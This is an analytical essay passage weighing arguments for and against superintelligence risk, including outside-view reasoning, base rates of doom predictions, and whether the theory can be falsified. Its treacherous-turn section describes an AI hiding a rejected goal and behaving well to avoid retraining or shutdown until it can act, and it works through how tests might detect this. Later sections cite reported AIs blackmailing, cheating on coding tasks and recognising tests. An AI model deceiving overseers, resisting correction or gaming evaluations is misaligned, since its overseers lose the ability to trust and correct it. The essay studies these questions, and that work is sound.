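Cegłowski found support in Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and thought it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, and the rebuttals to those, and each seemed just as obviously correct. He finally escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories also convinced him but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should just believe the professors of archaeology.

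He defended this as correct reasoning about probability. A convincing argument is evidence only if true claims convince the listener more often than false ones do. Suppose a listener gives a strange claim a 1% chance of being true, and would find the case for it convincing 90% of the time if it were true. If false claims of the same kind also convince this listener 90% of the time, being convinced leaves the probability at 1%. If false claims convince the listener only 30% of the time, the probability rises to 3%, and if they do so 5% of the time, it rises to 15%.

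Alexander's conclusion was more limited than the lesson Cegłowski drew. He still trusted his reasoning in most cases, and ignored it only for carefully constructed arguments, of a kind known to deceive people, in fields he knew little about. He thought nearly everyone is usually right to refuse strange ideas, and called this refusal a useful social safety valve. But he was glad that some people never learn to refuse them. He wrote that these people are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The edited version he later posted on Slate Star Codex makes both points.

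The original also describes a book that the rule didn't help Alexander judge. *Good Calories, Bad Calories* made a strong case that the medical establishment could be badly wrong, and he couldn't tell whether to dismiss it as another Velikovsky. He listed three arguments that even the smartest people he knew sensibly declined to live by, including Pascal's mugging and Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. The danger from AI was not on the list, and two years later he defended work on it against Matthews.

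Someone who decides to ignore an argument also needs to know whom to believe instead. Alexander could defer to the archaeologists, but in 2016 AI researchers disagreed with each other, so the rule did not make clear whom a listener should believe. Ernest Davis thought Bostrom's case had serious flaws, while Matthew Gray, in his reply for MIRI, named ten researchers, including Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, as evidence that the concern looked respectable even on the surface.

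One commenter on Alexander's essay thought people could do better than defer. This reader had been confused about human-level AI, but became fairly sure of the answer after reading papers and textbooks and talking to friends who did AI research. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Evidently, people can feel competent whether they judge a question well or badly. A record of their past judgements in the same field would show the difference, but nobody has one for superintelligence.

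### Signs of a religion

Gray counted eleven outside arguments in the talk. Some concern whether the belief is likely to be true, and others concern its effects on the people who hold it and on their industry. A true belief can have terrible effects, so the two kinds need separate answers.

Cegłowski put grandiosity first among the signs of error. He said that if trillions of future minds are at stake, no other problem is worth working on, an excuse he remembered from communism, when ordinary comforts had to wait until the world had been fixed. He also called the belief a religion for atheists, who get to imagine building a God instead of believing in one. In his description, the machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, it is either benevolent or the Devil, the matter is urgent, and the believers need money. He counted four routes to immortality in the belief: medical nanotechnology, scanning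 the brain into a computer, reconstructing the dead from other people's memories, and, if the world is a simulation, restoring them from a backup.

He thought anyone persuaded by AI risk also had to accept other transhumanist ideas, such as tiny machines that end scarcity and the colonisation of the galaxy. He said that enthusiasts reward one another for outlandishness, because reaching a strange conclusion shows the courage to follow an argument to the end. He compared their thought experiments to mercury, which fascinated the alchemists and gave peculiar ideas to those who handled it too much.

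Gray replied that beliefs often held together are still distinct. A person can think AI safety is important while thinking that galactic expansion is a waste of money or that nanotechnology is impossible. Cegłowski's own six premises support Gray's reply, since none of them mentions nanotechnology or other planets. An extra belief makes a conclusion less likely only if the conclusion depends on it. Bostrom's scenario of nanofactories releasing nerve gas is an example of how a machine might win, so a reader can reject it and keep the rest of the argument.

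On religion, Gray observed that medicine and faith both promise to heal the sick, and that the way to tell them apart is by their arguments and results. On grandiosity, he accepted that any given period is unlikely to be a turning point, but cited four that Hanson had listed: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture and the rise of industry. His answer about outlandishness was weaker. He had the impression that researchers paid more attention to Bostrom than to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas he thought less carefully reasoned, but he gave no figures.

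Even if all the claimed resemblances to religion are real, they weaken the argument less than Cegłowski suggested. If people would believe in superintelligence whether or not it was coming, their belief isn't evidence either way, and a listener should return to the probability they held before hearing of these believers. Going lower requires evidence that this sort of believer is drawn to false claims more than to true ones. Cults provide some evidence of that, but people also hoped to fly, cure plagues and reach the moon for reasons that had little to do with engineering, and all three became possible.

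### "The smart person's Kool Aid"

Dylan Evans (2015) had already made a harsher version of the charge in *The Great AI Swindle*, published on the website Edge. He wrote that some kinds of foolishness seem to afflict only the very intelligent, and gave worry about unfriendly AI as a prime example. Cegłowski similarly called many of the believers "freakishly smart" and wondered whether very smart minds were especially open to religious conversion here. Alexander's essay suggests this might happen because a sufficiently clever engineer has never lost badly to a bad argument, and so has never learned to be wary of arguments that sound good.

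Evans attributed the error to vanity and money. He thought it must be very rewarding to see oneself as one of the few far-sighted people who might save mankind, and rich donors had begun to pay to see themselves that way. He added that GiveWell, which evaluates charities by their cost-effectiveness, had refused to endorse any of the organisations involved. He didn't deny that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but he thought many other risks were more pressing and more probable.

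Clever people may well be more easily persuaded by a long, abstract argument that is false, but they are also more likely to follow one that is true. Their belief could therefore be evidence for or against the argument, and neither Evans nor Cegłowski offered data on which happens more often. The evidence from GiveWell is also weak, because an evaluator that asks for measured results will turn down a group working on an event that hasn't happened, whether or not the danger is real. Asking who benefits financially gives a reason to distrust both sides, since companies that sell AI gain when the public thinks it is safe.

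### The Wright brothers and the security guard

Gray agreed that a claim that looks crankish starts with a lower probability. But he held that a good argument "screens off" the oddity of its source, so that once a listener has understood the argument, the speaker's appearance adds almost nothing. An insult about a clown's costume works equally well whether he says that 2 + 2 is 4 or 5. Gray wanted critics to use objections that work only against a wrong claim, such as a proof that the clown's sum leads to 0 = 1.

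This is right for arithmetic, which the listener can check without trusting the clown, but Bostrom's argument includes factual claims about computers, brains and engineering. Chris Hallquist, commenting on Alexander's essay, pointed out that anyone who accepts such an argument from one person without looking further is trusting that person to get the facts right and leave out nothing important. The speaker's reliability therefore matters until the listener has checked the facts elsewhere, which Cegłowski's householder hasn't done after an hour on the doorstep.

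Gray's other reply was that the outside view would have dismissed people who turned out to be right. Many people had wrongly thought they could fly, so a gambler who relied on that pattern would have bet against the Wright brothers and lost. If the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have answered that almost nobody in history could credibly claim as much. Gray wrote that missing every "first" is acceptable when experiments are cheap, but not when they are expensive or fatal.

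But Gray chose these examples knowing how they ended. The gambler who lost by betting against the Wright brothers would have won by betting against nearly everyone who tried before them. Alexander later criticised this style of argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten, after reading a claim that AI would be safe because people had once worried needlessly about coffee. He wrote that one example proves only that something happened once, which everybody already knew. He then admitted that his own side did the same. He had liked Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd worked out how to produce one. The examples of the Wright brothers and Borlaug prove no more than Rutherford's does. The Wright brothers and Borlaug also had evidence for a sceptic, who could watch the aeroplane fly or inspect the wheat.

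A better case for Gray comes from Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), an essay about rules of thumb that fail only in the rare case that matters. In one of its examples, which Zvi Mowshowitz retells in *Rock is Strong*, a guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night. It is always the wind, so he learns to assume it is. Suppose one noise in 10,000 is a burglar who would take $50,000 of stock, and that checking would stop him. The guard is right to believe that any given noise is the wind, but checking is still worth $5 on average. Similarly, the outside view can justify doubting that superintelligence is dangerous without justifying a refusal to investigate, unless the odds of danger are so small that the case becomes a Pascal's mugging.

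### Which past predictions count?

Judging a claim by the record of similar claims requires deciding which claims are similar. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for Palladium magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor chose predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. He found no popular ones before the First World War. After it, many politicians and writers expected the next war to end civilisation, and later generations feared nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He argued that people lose interest in each predicted apocalypse when it hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

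That is seven predictions and no destroyed civilisation. One simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate for the next case = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The answer depends heavily on how the cases are grouped.

| Cases counted | Successes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Landau-Taylor's seven predictions | 0 | 11% |
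| The same predictions grouped as war, nuclear weapons and industry | 0 | 20% |
| 200 religious prophecies of the end (an invented number) | 0 | 0.5% |

Laplace's rule treats the cases as repeated trials with the same unknown chance, which they clearly aren't. Even so, the estimates range from a tenth to four times Carlsmith's original 5%, and a sceptic who prefers the lowest has to explain why AI belongs with religious prophecy. Landau-Taylor himself treated the two separately. Christian movements that awaited the Last Judgement expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas the fears he studied were of destruction by machines. AI fits both descriptions, since in Landau-Taylor's account Yudkowsky expects either extermination or, if people solve the problem of the machine's goals, utopia.

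Another difficulty with counting failed predictions of human extinction is that nobody would be alive to record one that came true, so any surviving observer will find that they all failed. Smaller disasters leave survivors, and the record of predictions about them is mixed. Alexander noted that the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS killed enormous numbers of people, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He argued that critics who use past panics as evidence have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and he thought nobody had done so. Landau-Taylor thought the record showed a strong public appetite for doom, but he didn't treat it as decisive either. He recommended judging each prediction on its technical merits and accepting none with a missing step.

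An individual forecaster's record is easier to interpret. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky, at about 20, expected nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and human extinction to follow by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more weight than the views of anyone else who had thought about the subject for a long time.

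Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would look better. He later wrote that he should have either dropped the post's overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. His method is still fair, because it compares a person's confident predictions with what happened. The failed predictions are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but they have much less bearing on Bostrom, who gave no date. Garfinkel still thought the risk deserved extremely serious attention.

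### Batman and the drains

Cegłowski's remaining outside arguments concern the harm the belief does. He thought it encouraged rich men to see themselves as Batman and to seek power so that they could fix the world before AI broke it. He called one form of this "AI cosplay". Bostrom had listed six skills a machine would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and Cegłowski said that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be following the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who had assigned teams to reinvent cities.

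Gray doubted that people interested in AI safety were worse in this respect than other programmers. He added that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security by asking whether Szilárd was pleasant. The charge is therefore not evidence against the danger, but Cegłowski also meant it as a complaint about what believers do, and later events gave that complaint some support. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create the companies that now lead the field. People who fear superintelligence can share Cegłowski's regret about this.

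Cegłowski ended by accusing people who worry about superintelligence of neglecting more urgent problems. He quoted a warning that if everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains, many will die of cholera. In 1945, physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb had checked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. He compared worrying about superintelligence to thinking only about that risk and forgetting that they were making nuclear weapons. He thought the urgent questions about machine learning were how people would use it to exploit one another, what careless designers would build into it, and who would control the surveillance it made possible.

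Gray expected attention to one danger from AI to attract attention to others. He also thought the distant dangers were harder to solve, so work on them needed to start earlier. If they turned out to be easy, little would be lost by starting early.

Later evidence on public opinion favours Gray. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports Hoes and Gilardi's finding that stories of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. But people can worry about both problems more easily than a regulator with ten inspectors can investigate both, and the review leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and government attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

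*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one way that talk of extinction might distract from present harms, which is by creating hype and attracting investment. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment instead, and that the investment then made people more worried about extinction. It grants that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from current harms.

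Experts' concerns about AI are spread across several risks rather than concentrated on one distant danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1% and dangerous capabilities with 21.6%. The results can't show what the experts would have chosen if nobody had written about superintelligence.

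### Does prominence vindicate them?

The people Cegłowski compared to a cult have since become hard to dismiss as marginal. MIRI's *The Problem* cites a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", a remark by the UN Secretary-General, and a State Department-commissioned report warning that loss of control over AI could threaten human extinction. Matthews found the silence of such institutions reassuring in 2015, but he is no longer reassured.

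Prominence does weaken the comparison with robed visitors, because a listener can no longer treat the belief itself as a sign of eccentricity. How much it adds to the case for danger depends on whether the newcomers reached their views independently. Suppose ten experts are each twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real. Ten alarms multiply the odds of danger by 1,024 if the experts judge separately, but only double them if nine are trusting the tenth. Alexander warned against treating shared reasoning as independent evidence among sceptics too, since they may all be applying one rule of thumb. By MIRI's own account, the Secretary-General was acknowledging that researchers had raised the alarm, so his remark shouldn't count as a further expert opinion.

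Success in business is even weaker evidence. Altman's rise shows that he was right to expect a great deal from AI, but a company can grow very large whether its product eventually proves dangerous or safe. The believers have also changed their argument. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that the two used to rely on a sudden intelligence explosion and have since tried to adopt a much broader view, closer to that of mainstream researchers. People persuaded by the newer version may still reject the argument that Cegłowski heard in 2016.

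## The charge that no evidence could count against the theory

In 2016 two critics suggested that nothing could count as evidence for or against the argument for superintelligence risk. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, called people who expected superintelligence "Singularitarians" and wrote that their view was "irrefutable" because it was "unconstrained by reason and evidence". New Savanna's *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017), a blog post about the essay, praised this line in particular. Five months after Floridi's essay, Cegłowski told an audience in Zagreb that AI risk was "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment.

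### "If" and "could"

Floridi had worked out his reasoning the year before in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, a newsletter article from spring 2015. He observed that believers often put their view as a conditional: if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. He agreed, but pointed out that humanity would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and that nobody prepares for them.

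Other believers fall back on saying that a superintelligence could appear. Floridi also agreed with this, but only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. A man who already feels unwell has a reason to change his plans, because he could be sick tomorrow. He has no such reason just because he could be a butterfly dreaming that it is a man, or because an unknown relative could have just died and left him $10 million.

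Some people did argue the way Floridi described. The Next Web (2016) answered an earlier article of his by pointing out that something that hasn't happened yet can still happen. It added that Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, made the danger a matter of common sense. Floridi already had a reply to that, which was that growth that looks exponential often levels off. He illustrated it with a joke from The Economist that the average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014, so at that rate turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years.

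Bostrom gave reasons for thinking human-level AI "somewhat likely" this century, so his argument relies on more than mere possibility. Simeone (2022) quotes an Italian magazine article that presented Bostrom and Floridi as opposite camps, but Floridi had accepted that superintelligence would be dangerous if it were built, which grants much of what Bostrom says about goals and power. Cegłowski took nearly the opposite position to Floridi's, accepting that superintelligence is possible but doubting that it would be dangerous.

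Floridi also had a factual reason for finding superintelligence implausible. He wrote that scientists had no idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because they understood so little about the brain. Scientists can make progress on both, so this reason is open to evidence, even if the believers' faith is not. He offered a bet, promising to eat a plateful of aubergines, which he hated, if before 16 July 2018 a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell computers from people by talking to them. No program did. He wished Singularitarians would be as bold as Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, who predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996 and, when it didn't, put his article in a food processor and drank it the next year.

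An example in the Aeon essay shows how hard it can be to agree on what an observation means. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and withdrew it 16 hours later because it was praising Hitler. Floridi took this as proof of how trivial AI was, since Tay had merely absorbed the messages people sent it. A reader of Bostrom could equally take it as a small case of engineers failing to control what their system learned. Tay was evidence that superintelligence was not near, but it did little to undermine the claim that superintelligence would be difficult to control.

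### Three complaints in one word

"Unfalsifiable" can mean at least three things when critics say it about superintelligence:

- Untestable in principle: no possible observation would count against the claim.
- Untestable today: some observation would count against it, but nobody can make that observation yet.
- Protected from evidence: people can make the observation, but believers explain it away.

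Bostrom's claim is testable in principle. Suppose people build a superintelligence and it runs hospitals for a century without causing a catastrophe. Compare a forecaster who gave catastrophe a 95% chance with one who gave it 5%. That outcome was 19 times as likely on the second forecast (0.95 / 0.05), so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by 19 to 1. The same outcome would count less against Bostrom's claim, because he wrote only that extinction "could easily" follow, and a hedged forecast is harder to test than a confident one.

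A forecast also needs a date, because no number of years without a catastrophe can disprove the claim that an AI will destroy humanity one day. Floridi complained that Singularitarians prefer dates close enough to worry about but too far off for them to be around when the prediction fails. That complaint is fair for undated predictions of doom, but not for Carlsmith's estimate, which had a deadline of 2070.

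Cegłowski's comparison of AI risk with string theory was about what people could test at the time. String theorists propose that particles are tiny vibrating strings, but no accelerator comes close to the energies needed to see them. Cegłowski said that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing quoted the line in 2026 without the last four words, which made a limit of 2016 technology sound permanent.

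The comparison with string theory is only partly right. AI researchers build more capable systems every year and can use them to test how training affects behaviour. But they can't safely run the decisive experiment, because it requires a machine that could overpower them, whereas a physicist whose string theory turns out to be wrong loses only some years of work. A claim that can't be tested today may also still be true. Physicists had to settle on paper whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, though Cegłowski noted that they could rely on well-understood laws, which nobody has for minds.

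Cegłowski also complained that believers can protect their ideas from evidence by building "crystal palaces of thought", climbing inside and pulling the ladder up behind them. This is a charge against people, so it may be true of only some believers. Gray, in his reply for MIRI, did list five cruxes of his disagreement with Cegłowski. But most of them are general beliefs about power or motives, and he didn't say what evidence would make him give them up. The exception is his claim about how quickly a self-improving machine could double its ability, which someone could eventually measure.

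### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn is critics' best reason for saying that no evidence could count against his theory. Suppose training leaves a machine with a goal its makers would reject. If they find out, they will retrain it or switch it off, and it will never reach the goal. Under instrumental convergence, the machine has a reason to avoid both, so it does what its makers want. As it becomes more capable, it behaves better because it better understands what they hope to see. Once they can't stop it, it no longer has a reason to pretend.

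A safe machine and one waiting for a chance to act against its makers would therefore both pass a test that their makers gave them. Passing may still be some evidence of safety, and Bayes' rule, a formula for how far to change a belief in light of new evidence, can be used to work out how strong that evidence is.

Take an AI that is equally likely to be safe or deceptive. In some test, a safe AI behaves well with a probability of 0.99, because even a safe system makes mistakes. A deceptive one behaves well with a probability of 0.95, because it occasionally gives itself away. (These figures are invented.) The chance that it is deceptive is then:

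after good behaviour: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 49%

after bad behaviour: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 83%

Good behaviour lowers the chance of deception from 50% to 49%, while bad behaviour raises it to 83%. On these figures the theory is open to evidence, but a passed test gives very little reassurance. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the chance before the test. The AI behaves well 97% of the time, and 97% of 49% plus 3% of 83% comes to 50%. Someone who would become more worried after bad behaviour must therefore become at least slightly less worried after good behaviour. A believer who treats every scandal as confirmation and every quiet year as meaningless breaks this rule, and can fairly be accused of protecting the theory from evidence.

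How much a test can reveal depends on how well a deceptive AI can hide. In this table, a safe AI always has a 0.99 chance of behaving well.

| Chance that a deceptive AI behaves well | Belief in deception after good behaviour | Belief in deception after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 34% | 98% |

In the top row, deception is perfect, so the test provides no evidence either way. If every possible test were like that, the critics would be right that the treacherous turn can't be tested. The bottom row shows a good test, which would catch half the deceivers.

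Whether a long record of passed tests is reassuring depends on whether every deceiver could slip up on each test. If an AI passes 100 such tests and each gives a deceiver a fresh 5% chance of slipping up, the probability of deception drops from 50% to below 2%. But if one deceiver in 20 is clumsy and soon gives itself away, while the other 19 recognise every test and never slip up, more tests make no difference once the clumsy ones have failed. Researchers can investigate which case is closer to the truth, for example by checking whether an AI behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.

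The scenario also requires the machine to have a lasting goal, know that people are watching it, and plan far ahead. A program that doesn't meet these conditions can't be waiting to betray anyone, so its good behaviour is genuine. But that behaviour is poor evidence of how a later version that meets them would act.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AIs built by anything like current methods will end up with goals very different from human ones and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Two months later Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book's method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, making the charge at greater length than Cegłowski had in his talk nine years earlier. The three had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and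 they opened by noting that critics thought the company's work would destroy the world.

They said it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They wanted a theory that predicted something about earlier systems, and called a theory that predicted only the behaviour of future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". In the chapter with the book's main argument, they found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, but effectively no research on real AIs.

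An online appendix to the book did offer six kinds of evidence, including AIs blackmailing people and cheating on programming tasks, AIs choosing in an invented scenario to let a person die, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares thought this was just what their theory of alien drives predicted. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of it was rare and recognisably human, noting that Hitler was a real person. But this reply makes their own "human drives" theory difficult to refute too, because people have blackmailed, cheated, lied and murdered throughout history, and it is hard to think of any wickedness that would count as alien. A commenter signing as S.K., who went through the essay passage by passage, suggested one candidate for alien behaviour, a fascination with spirals that several chatbots had developed and nobody could explain. S.K. also doubted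 that human drives would be much comfort, given what people had done under the Nazis.

The essay's appeal to ordinary experience carries more weight. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations the training never covered, and as of November 2025 they had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues wrote that plotting was what the theory "would most naturally predict". If so, the theory does make a prediction about existing systems, and the prediction has failed, so they can't also say that it makes none. They argued that the theory was unfalsifiable whether Yudkowsky and Soares had reinterpreted old claims or had always been vague. But it was unfalsifiable only if it had always been vague. If Yudkowsky and Soares had reinterpreted their claims, the evidence had refuted the original theory and its supporters wouldn't admit it.

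S.K. denied that the theory predicts plotting yet. No existing AI could survive without people, so one that killed them all would gain nothing, and one that had no hope of taking over might not bother to try. The best systems also seem to detect when they are being tested. This defends the theory, but if AIs will plot only when they can win, people should expect to see nothing until it is too late, which is what made the critics suspicious. The reply would be more useful if it included a forecast of what AIs will do as they get closer to being able to win, or in a test that convinces them they already can.

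### Why friendliness proves so little, and to whom

Yudkowsky and Soares had explained in the book why they gave little weight to chatbots' friendliness. A company trains an AI until it says that it is friendly and here to serve, so the statement is weak evidence about what is going on inside the AI. Many different goals could lead it to act friendly, and most of them would turn out badly if a much more powerful AI pursued them.

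Barnett and colleagues answered that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Many possible goals would lead a person to share cookies, and perhaps most of them are not generous, but it would be absurd to suspect a plot without specific evidence.

People have eaten billions of office cookies and almost nobody has died. Nobody suspects the colleague because the chance of poison is tiny before anyone takes a bite. The cookies add very little evidence, because a poisoner would bring them too. Similarly, someone who starts by giving deception a 1% chance should still put it below 5% after the bad behaviour in the example above, while someone who starts at 50% should raise it to 83%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and neither has shielded a theory from evidence. They disagree about the starting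 probability, and superintelligence has no track record from which to estimate it.

Yudkowsky and Soares get their high starting figure partly from evolution. Natural selection favored people who had descendants, and people ended up loving ice cream, which nobody could easily have predicted. They expect gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, to be just as unpredictable. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can act only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent resembles the way a brain learns. Children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too. S.K. pointed out that plenty of people brought up to condemn sex outside marriage have it anyway.

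Neither analogy is a test, but both concern how training shapes goals, which researchers can study by experiment. A lack of evidence is therefore harder to excuse here than in any other part of the theory. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay argued that many claims about AI risk have to rest on logic, since the behaviour in question may not appear until systems are very capable, and that complaining about missing data doesn't answer a logical argument. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a premise about what gradient descent produces is a factual claim that logic can't establish.

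The same commenter made the better point that when researchers do get an AI to deceive them in an experiment, critics dismiss the result as artificial or say the researchers provoked it. Sceptics who ask for evidence and then reject every demonstration because researchers set it up are also making their position impossible to refute. They can reasonably object to a particular experiment, but they should be able to describe one they would accept.

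### Predicting the end without the middle

Barnett had made a version of this complaint before, in a reply to MIRI about its plans for communicating with the public. He wrote that its researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before doom, which made their theories appear unfalsifiable. Several of them seemed to put the chance of human extinction this century above 80% without a worldwide pause, while he put it below 20%. He thought anyone with a model good enough to justify 80% should be able to use it to predict something sooner.

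Yudkowsky's answer was that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Barnett called this a cop-out. The people who joined the argument tried out one comparison after another:

- Climate scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. (They also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070, a critic replied, and would look suspicious if they didn't.)
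- An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, though perhaps not what colour it is.
- Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have done so within the hour.
- A weak player can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but can be sure of losing to it.

The atom and the chess program show that Yudkowsky's principle is sometimes correct, but in both cases the prediction rests on evidence. Physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Barnett accepted that chemists can predict the final state of a reaction better than its intermediate stages, because they have strong theory and evidence about where reactions settle, but he had seen nothing comparable for AI. He also questioned the chess analogy, which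 assumes that people and AIs are playing a game that only one side can win, that all the people form one player and all the AIs another, and that the AI wants to win at all. The analogy also leaves unclear whether "winning" means killing everyone or merely ending up richer.

The critic who used the asteroid example asked for the right amount of prediction. It would be unfair to expect MIRI to predict everything that happens on the way to superintelligence, but if its theory is true, we should see some things before then that would otherwise be surprising.

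Other participants discussed what it means for evidence to count against a theory. One applied the balancing rule described above to MIRI's researchers, who had grown more confident over the years. This participant argued that they must have seen something that was more likely if they were right, so seeing the opposite should have made them less confident. On this reasoning, their theory had been falsifiable all along, though the participant found that people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny it. Another argued that ChatGPT counts against a prediction about self-improving superintelligence only if ChatGPT is a good guide to how such a machine will work.

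Both remarks treat falsifiability as a relation between rival theories. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, wanted a scientific theory to rule out some observations completely. Hardly any forecast about AI does that. By a looser standard, an observation counts against a theory if a rival theory made it more likely. By that standard, friendly chatbots are strong evidence against the claim that AIs of this ability would be openly hostile. But they barely help us choose between the theory that AIs will always be friendly and the theory that they will be friendly until they become powerful, because both predicted friendly chatbots.

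This only partly answers Barnett. If the pessimist's theory and the optimist's agree about everything that happens before superintelligence, nothing before then can refute or support the pessimist. Someone who accepts this cannot use recent events to justify being more than 80% sure, and must base that confidence entirely on theory.

The speed of AI progress affects how long the two theories will continue to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work on the first try against one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They say AIs will spend time in a position like that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They also note that OpenAI's language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because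 the company kept finding and patching problems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to enslaved dragons, which would roast their owners on reaching maturity whether they had grown quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist. But even if slow growth didn't make a dragon any safer, it would give its owners years to see how it treats animals it can already overpower. AI developers would have almost no time for similar observations if an intelligence explosion lasted only a weekend.

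### Is "AI will be safe" any easier to test?

Optimism about superintelligence is easier to falsify than pessimism in one respect. A single unsafe superintelligence would refute the claim that all of them will be safe, whereas no number of safe ones would refute the claim that some will be catastrophic. But the counterexample might leave no one able to observe it, and few optimists make the claim in that form. They usually say that problems will appear gradually and that engineers will fix them. Pessimists can describe almost any good behaviour as a disguise, and this form of optimism has a similar weakness, because its supporters can describe almost any incident short of disaster as a problem that engineers are fixing.

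Each side could make its view easier to test by naming in advance the results that would count against it. An optimist might say that if AIs still hide what they are doing from their overseers after three years of serious attempts to stop them, fixing problems gradually has failed. A pessimist might say that if researchers learn to identify an AI's goals reliably and keep finding harmless ones as systems grow more capable, the case for alien goals is much weaker. Bets also help. One commenter on the essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of powerful AI. A pessimist can't collect on a bet about extinction, but both sides can bet on earlier events.

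Floridi thought that believers in superintelligence had to supply the evidence. In a later version of his argument he borrowed Bertrand Russell's hypothetical teapot, which orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but those who believe in it have no grounds to object when others don't. Floridi would take superintelligence more seriously if somebody showed him something in computer science that made it even remotely plausible. Barnett gave a similar reason for starting with a low estimate of the risk, which was that new technologies have not wiped out humanity in the past.

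That seems right for belief, but the burden of proof can shift when people are deciding what to do. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. A company that sets out to build a superintelligence is making a decision for everybody, so it is reasonable to ask it for evidence of safety. The teapot example involves no such decision. MIRI wants governments to halt work on the most advanced AI worldwide, which would deprive people of whatever good that AI could have done, so it should offer more evidence than someone who only wants a few million dollars for research. Barnett thought MIRI's informal arguments were far too weak for what it was asking.

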